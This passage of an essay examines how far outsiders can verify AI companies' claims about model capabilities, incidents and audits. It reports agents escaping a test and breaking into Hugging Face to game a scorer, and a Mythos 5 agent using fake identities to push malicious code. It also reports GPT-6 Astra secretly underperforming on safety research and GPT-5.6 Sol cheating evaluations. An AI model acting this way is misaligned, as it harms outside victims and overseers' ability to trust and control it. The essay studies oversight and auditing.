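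Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions match the encryption people use or that an attack would matter in practice. The main result was a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, meaning that its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an exponential algorithm might take 2^1,024 steps, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2^100, which is still far too many for any attacker. A reader who knew only that the proof was correct could easily have concluded that AI had broken the new encryption.

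An outside panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) alongside the papers. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards for encryption meant to survive quantum computers. It expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, wrote in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

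The review therefore accepted the mathematics but found narrower grounds for alarm. Readers don't have to rely on the panel, because the papers are public and any cryptographer who disagrees can point out the mistake. The verdict is still provisional because the panel reached it within days, whereas HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review before Mythos Preview found its weakness.

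Anthropic could publish the lattice papers because they did not put current systems in immediate danger. The discoveries behind the US agencies' warning that week about encryption now in use remain secret, and publishing them might have been riskier. US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from them, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that they were separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Outsiders have only the word of officials and companies for these discoveries. The officials' word is some evidence, since they don't sell AI models. The companies could provide a little more by publishing hashes of the discoveries now, which would let them prove later what they knew in December 2026.

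### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's report of a Chinese spying campaign was much harder to check. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had detected the attackers in mid-September 2025. The attackers had told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and had split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations they targeted.

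Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its successes to the attackers and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. That detail makes the report somewhat more believable, because it makes Claude look less impressive.

Critics noted that Anthropic's report left out technical traces, such as the attacker's network addresses and domain names, that would have let other defenders check it. Defenders can search their own records for these traces, and if two organisations find the same address, they have some evidence that the same group attacked both. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Anthropic also gave no public evidence for attributing the attack to China.

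Anthropic's claim that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work was equally hard to assess, because the company did not explain how it had measured the work. If the AI issues 5,000 commands and a person makes six decisions, the AI did over 99% of the work as measured by number of actions, even though the person made all the important choices. Anthropic also first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this soon after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second. The two rates differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, and outsiders had no logs to check which was right.

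Withholding some of this evidence is reasonable. Secrecy protects victims and confidential sources, and it keeps future attackers from learning how Anthropic detected this group. These reasons apply less to network addresses, which other companies regularly publish without naming victims. But the usual traces might not have proved much, because the attackers relied mainly on freely available tools that many other people also use.

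*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the campaign one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind. It offers no evidence beyond Anthropic's disclosure, so it should not count as a second source on the campaign. It also describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to speed up the work but directed every stage. That case makes it more plausible that attackers used Claude in the way Anthropic described, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI did nearly all the work.

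### The four cases compared

| Case | Who could check | When | Risk of publishing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flaws behind hash commitments | Maintainers, then anyone | Maintainers when they receive a report, the public when Anthropic opens the file | High until users have installed a fix |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Anyone able to run the calculation | At once | Almost none |
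| Lattice papers | Anyone can run the Lean check, but judging the danger takes a cryptographer | At once for the proofs, within days for their practical importance | Low, because the attack does not break current standards |
| 2025 espionage report | Victims and investigators with access to the evidence | No date set for the public | Moderate for victims and methods of detection, lower for network addresses |

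The easiest results to check were the least dangerous, because danger is the main reason for secrecy. A company can therefore build a good record on harmless results and leave its most alarming claims untested. The seeds and the lattice papers are strong evidence that Anthropic's models can do difficult mathematics, but they are little help in judging whether its account of the spying campaign was accurate.

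Hash commitments would not have solved the problem with that account either. Anthropic could have sealed its logs in November 2025 and opened them a year later, but the hash would show only that the company had not since changed a file it had produced itself. Only someone else who saw part of the attack, such as a victim, a network operator or one of the authorities that Anthropic informed, could confirm that it happened as described. Any of them could compare their records with Anthropic's in private, then state publicly whether the two agreed, without naming any targets.

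## When companies disclose their own failures

A company's admission of failure is usually easier to believe than a boast, but the company can still explain the failure in a favourable way. How far this holds depends on what outsiders later find. Outsiders had their own records in two of the three main cases from 2026, but not in the espionage campaign.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running two models through the hacking test ExploitGym, with their usual safeguards off and no direct connection to the internet. Copies of the models, working as agents, found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which stated that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which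 model was responsible.

OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, after the two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI went public on 21 July.

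In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. Its staff had connected its agent to the break-in four days after the victim published, while investigating something else, but many readers of the announcement would have concluded that OpenAI caught the break-in itself. Reuters soon reported that OpenAI had taken days to realise its agent was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* noted that OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but named none. OpenAI later gave dates that confirmed the delay.

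Other facts came out in stages. On 28 July, Reuters reported that the agents had also reached the computing platform Modal Labs, and OpenAI disclosed the same day that they had entered four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that short update with Hugging Face's 23-page report. In August, OpenAI researchers added that the agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026).

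OpenAI disclosed the most damaging facts on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, and they decided the test could continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the technical report still omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

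Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. OpenAI had told the public that the agents were after a test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report, found that within hours of contacting one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described the aim as finding solutions.

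OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry and could redact non-public information. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the account of the missed warnings rests on OpenAI's word, though OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent them.

### The British institute's test

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published its findings on 4 August.

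AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI also admitted its own mistakes. It had left the internet open, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. Some faulty prompts made the task look impossible within its limits. These admissions are embarrassing for a government body that specialises in testing dangerous models. The mistakes don't fully excuse the model, which also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

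Anthropic first responded that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This response drew attention to the test more than to the model. By 23 October, when it published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic was calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

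The same day, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed on whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The cause matters to customers because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may not behave well in real use.

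### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

In the third case, OpenAI both found the failure and published it first. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research, so OpenAI gave the model matched programming tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model completed about 10% of the graded items on the tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on the others. The model did not tell users that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

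OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. It also admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause, although the gap had grown during training.

Customers had been using the model for two months by then, so OpenAI was not especially quick to tell them. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the comparison, which makes the evidence for the size of the gap weaker than for the other two failures. However, OpenAI was under less outside pressure to admit this one.

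### Whether a failure advertises power

Sceptics can object that an admission may also be a boast, since only a capable model can misbehave impressively. OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face supports this objection. It described its own models' misbehaviour as an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and also encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

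But the objection explains the wording of the announcement better than OpenAI's decision to make it. OpenAI could have advertised its models' hacking skill by publishing their test scores. The missed alerts show only poor control. The incident also set the company back, as it stopped work on the research model that had led the attack and delayed the release of Astra. Days before the technical report came out, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

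Hugging Face, the victim, also published details that made the agents look less formidable. It counted about 17,600 actions in the attack and reported that most of them failed. An AI company that wanted to use the incident as an advertisement could not control what Hugging Face published.

The objection is weakest when a company discloses covert underperformance. A model that secretly does bad work when it has doubts about a task might impress some people, but a business would have to check everything it produced.

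### Who else already knew

An admission says more about a company's honesty if the company could have kept quiet. Suppose that disclosing a failure costs D, and that hiding it costs C if it comes out, which happens with probability p. A company that cares only about money discloses when:

p × C > D

If disclosing a failure costs $50 million and a discovered cover-up costs $200 million, a company that considers only money will disclose only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Even a dishonest company would probably have disclosed in OpenAI's position, because the chance of discovery was close to 100%. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and law enforcement had a report of the attack.

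Anthropic's July admissions were more voluntary. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. While preparing records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened its search to about 481 million records.

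In July Anthropic had also called the incidents closer to operational failures, because a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake and the models had described their targets as simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real.

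The damaging facts in OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident also held up, but the reassuring parts, about how OpenAI had found the activity and what the agents' goals were, turned out to be misleading or doubtful. Readers should therefore give more credit to the parts of an admission that hurt the company, and treat its explanations and promises of improvement like any other company assurance.

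| Failure | Who found it | First to publish | Delay | Could the company have stayed silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face | 3 days after the attack ended for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | Hardly |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | AISI | AISI | 7 days after discovery | No, because AISI held the evidence |
| Anthropic's own test incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Over three months for the earliest disclosed in July | Probably |
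| Covert underperformance | OpenAI | OpenAI | Two months after the model's release | Probably |

### What openness costs

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of these hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents, but Hugging Face would have kept looking for its attacker even if OpenAI had disclosed nothing. Their broader worry is fair, because no independent body would have uncovered a failure that no victim noticed.

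An AI company that has announced no incidents may have had none, may not have looked, or may be hiding them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers will read a seller's silence as bad news if they know the seller has information and could prove it, but this argument fails when buyers can't tell whether the seller has anything to report. Anthropic's figure of 481 million records helps a little, because "we found nothing" is more informative when a company states how thoroughly it searched.

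Some evidence suggests that openness brings bad publicity. Axios took its headline about OpenAI's missed warnings from OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI had also attracted a scornful headline in July for disclosing too little. The Alabama subpoena came before the full report, so it was more a consequence of the incident than of OpenAI's candour.

METR's researchers wrote that they were "consciously aware" that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but readers can't know how much harsher the report would have been if METR had not needed other companies to cooperate in future.

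A month after AISI published its findings, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. Paul Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. No evidence links the decision to the findings, though it could look like punishment for bad news. Anthropic had restricted the model to American organisations and wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access.

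Other evidence suggests that companies can disclose failures without serious harm to their business. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed hacking incidents within weeks of OpenAI doing so, though disclosure may do less damage when a rival is already in trouble. In November, less than four months after Anthropic's first admissions, investors bought its shares at a price above the advertised range. We still can't tell whether companies do better by staying silent, because nobody can count the ones that successfully hid a failure.

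### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

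The Aviation Safety Reporting System works in this way:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone for details.
3. They remove the reporter's identity and return the part of the form that carries the name, stamped as proof of filing.
4. They add the anonymous account to a public database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

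The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which are not kept confidential. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a person who reported the violation within ten days, provided it was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence. The person must also have had no FAA violations in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

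The reports are useful for identifying kinds of hazard, but they can't show how common each one is, because people choose whether to file. Anonymity would also be much harder to preserve in AI, since a report that a thousand agents had escaped from a test would point to only a handful of companies. The scheme might work better for individual employees who report near misses than for a company whose agents have already broken into someone else's systems.

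The FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes, but went on flying them for several days with the consent of an FAA supervisor. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million. A similar programme for AI companies would also need to require them to stop a violation at once, and have someone without close ties to the company check that it had done so.

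METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major AI developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A shared record would spread the bad publicity across the industry, so a company would have less reason to regret being the first to disclose a failure.

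## What independent auditors can see and publish

METR's researchers could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them into its offices and showed them its records. Seven months earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed making such access routine. It defines a frontier AI audit as a third party's use of non-public information to check whether a leading AI company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such checks, so the proposal comes partly from people who would do the auditing.

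### Why publication is not enough

A full account of a safeguard helps people who want to get around it, and details of training help competitors, so a company has reasons not to answer its critics by publishing everything. Much of the other information takes an expert to interpret. Companies' published results often leave out the exact conditions of a test, so readers can't tell whether a result would hold elsewhere or whether staff softened a bad one. A company may also use its most dangerous models only internally, where customers can't try them.

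Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI system permanently deleting important files
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- harm that grows out of people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI. This is a reasonable test for harms that have already happened, but it can't show whether the list covers new ones. They also found that the companies' policies fully covered only information security.

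An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. The auditor may examine the best-known product while a riskier version runs inside the company or at a partner's. Staff may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test, which changes how the model behaves. Safe parts may also combine into something unsafe, as when the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage report split their work into tasks that looked harmless. Finally, a company that protects its public product well may still secure its stored models badly, and a thief who copies a model can run it without the safeguards.

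Auditors would therefore look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because even an unannounced large training run uses a great deal of computing power, which an auditor with good enough records could notice.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Examining a whole company takes far more work than testing one model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

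**AAL-1** gives limited assurance. The auditor spends a few weeks or months on one AI system and can query several versions of the model, switch safety filters on and off, read the model's written reasoning and interview a few key staff. The auditor has to take the company's word for most other things, including how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a model that the company did not mention.

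At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor works over several months and also sees samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents and the company's internal arguments that its systems are safe. It interviews staff in several departments, reruns some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It could then conclude that the company's test results were accurate and that staff followed the release rules. It still has to trust that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

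At AAL-3, the high assurance level, auditors stay for years and may examine any system or decision. They have full access to the models' internal workings, continuously monitor releases and computing use, and read internal messages about safety. They could conclude that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. That conclusion would depend on their monitoring tools working properly and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

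At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, inspect hardware, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

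In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon.

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In October 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $5 million in revenue every half hour, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies.

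The most important difference for the dispute about marketing is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes, carelessness and some selective reporting, but are much less likely to detect deliberate deception. So a reader who suspects a company of lying has good reason to stay suspicious after a favourable audit of any kind now available.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

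Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but another of Reuters' sources pointed out that information about how risky a model is can overlap with the information a company most wants to protect.

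METR's first results, published on 5 November, confirmed this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that competitors could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

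The redactions were heavier than in METR's earlier, shallower work. An auditor that sees more confidential information also has more that it can't publish. For the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

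Even so, the public learned something new from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

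The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it suggested a larger margin than the company believed it had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report could not have compared the two versions.

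### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, are narrower.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the non-profit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a serious problem in one of these models without the public hearing about it. Transluce will, however, publish which of its requests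 OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether models try to undermine it when used inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule keeps office rumours out of the reports, but gives OpenAI some control over what its most candid employees can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can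 disclose the refusal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth company, Goodfire, will study how the models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. An assessor who can't talk freely to staff may never learn which questions to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

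### Government testers

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mostly test models and safeguards. In 2024 the two bodies, then called UK AISI and US AISI, separately tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the safeguards. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and internal safety guidance. Anthropic gave researchers from both governments access to its system for detecting attempts to get around safeguards.

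Government testers are more credible than most private evaluators because their income doesn't come from AI companies. But they still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

The table places each arrangement on the scale. The placements required judgement, because an evaluator may have deep access to only a very small part of a company.

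| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Control of publication | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and the private risk report | So far, AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact but not veto | AAL-2 for this subject |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model in training, and monitoring records | One large training run | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
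| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Attempts by models to undermine control | OpenAI can redact and must confirm some staff statements | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can redact, nothing on internal-only models | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and repairing training | Goodfire will publish some findings | Not mainly an audit |
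| AISI | Early models, some without safeguards | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Terms rarely public | AAL-1 |
| CAISI | Early models and some safeguard systems | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Terms rarely public | AAL-1 |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because its staff could compare the company's public statements with internal evidence. It falls well short of AAL-3 because METR has no right to examine whatever it chooses and had been working inside the company for only weeks when it reported. Apollo has the months of access that AAL-2 requires, but it sees selected material and needs OpenAI to confirm some of what it hears. Goodfire may see more of a model's internals than an ordinary AAL-2 auditor would, but its work is mainly a service to OpenAI, and deep access alone does not make that work an audit.

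### What auditors could say about one claim

Suppose a company announces that its safeguards stop its AI from helping anyone break into a computer network. An auditor would first have to ask which products the claim covers and how determined an attacker the safeguards are meant to stop. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, and this claim about misuse has the same fault.

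An AAL-1 auditor would attack the safeguards for a few weeks. AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In six hours of expert work, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI could therefore refute the claim for the version it tested but not confirm it for the version on sale. If its attacks had failed, it could have reported only that its testers found no way through in the time they had.

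At AAL-2, the auditor would check that the safeguards it tested are the ones customers use, and would look at some of the company's other products. Suppose that in a month people attempt misuse 9,500 times through the main product and 500 times through a version built for a business partner. The main product blocks 99% of attempts, so 95 get through. The partner's version has no filter, so all 500 get through. An auditor who tested only the main product would correctly report that its safeguards block 99% of attempts, but would miss 84% of the successful misuse. An AAL-2 auditor would probably find the unfiltered version if it were one of the products it looked at, and might miss it otherwise.

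An AAL-3 auditor could report that the safeguards were running on every product, and would receive an alert if staff weakened a safeguard. An AAL-4 auditor could add that the company was very unlikely to be running a secret version without the safeguards. Neither could rule out a new jailbreak that works. A higher level gives readers much more confidence in the company's honesty, but only somewhat more confidence that its safeguards would withstand untried attacks.

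### What limits an audit

Audits go out of date quickly. METR's November review covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July, almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review a company's management once or twice a year, its major releases as they happen, and its fast-changing software continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically when the company changed something the conclusion depended on. This is a good solution in principle, but it needs the continuous access that AAL-3 provides. Until auditors have that access, they can at least date their conclusions and name the versions they tested.

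Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 if it counted as success, and 71 if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. METR also observed the model reasoning about its test environment.

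METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. A model that behaved much better might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that tests before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to internal systems. The new arrangements at OpenAI therefore include training records and the models' behaviour in everyday internal use. A model is less able to fake good behaviour for an auditor who reads old records, though it may still behave differently if it expects the company to monitor it.

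Qualified auditors are scarce, and METR appears in both companies' programmes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. Reuters found that one measure under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make the shortage of auditors worse.

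Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. A small team can also accomplish a lot with proper access. METR reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Auditors' closeness to the companies is harder to fix, because the people who understand these systems best have often worked alongside those who build them. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator was competent or too friendly to the company. Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of what those scientists would need to make that judgment.

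A company can also use a favourable audit as advertising. Anthropic could truthfully quote METR's view that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and leave out METR's view that the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR has tried to prevent such misuse by warning readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR added that OpenAI's review had not changed any of the evaluation's conclusions.

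A published audit may also make a company look better than it did when the auditors arrived. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but the report should still record what the auditors first found.

A company has an advantage if it can choose which audit reports to publish. Suppose an auditor passes 95% of companies with sound safeguards and 20% of those with weak ones. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely if the safeguards are sound, and should raise a reader's estimate that they are sound from 50% to 83%. If the company can commission three such auditors and publish only a favourable report, one with weak safeguards will get at least one pass about 49% of the time, provided the auditors' errors are independent. The ratio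 falls to about 2, and the reader's estimate should rise only to 67%. Companies would lose this advantage if they had to announce every audit before it began and auditors could publish the result whatever it was.

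## Who pays the auditor, and what other industries show

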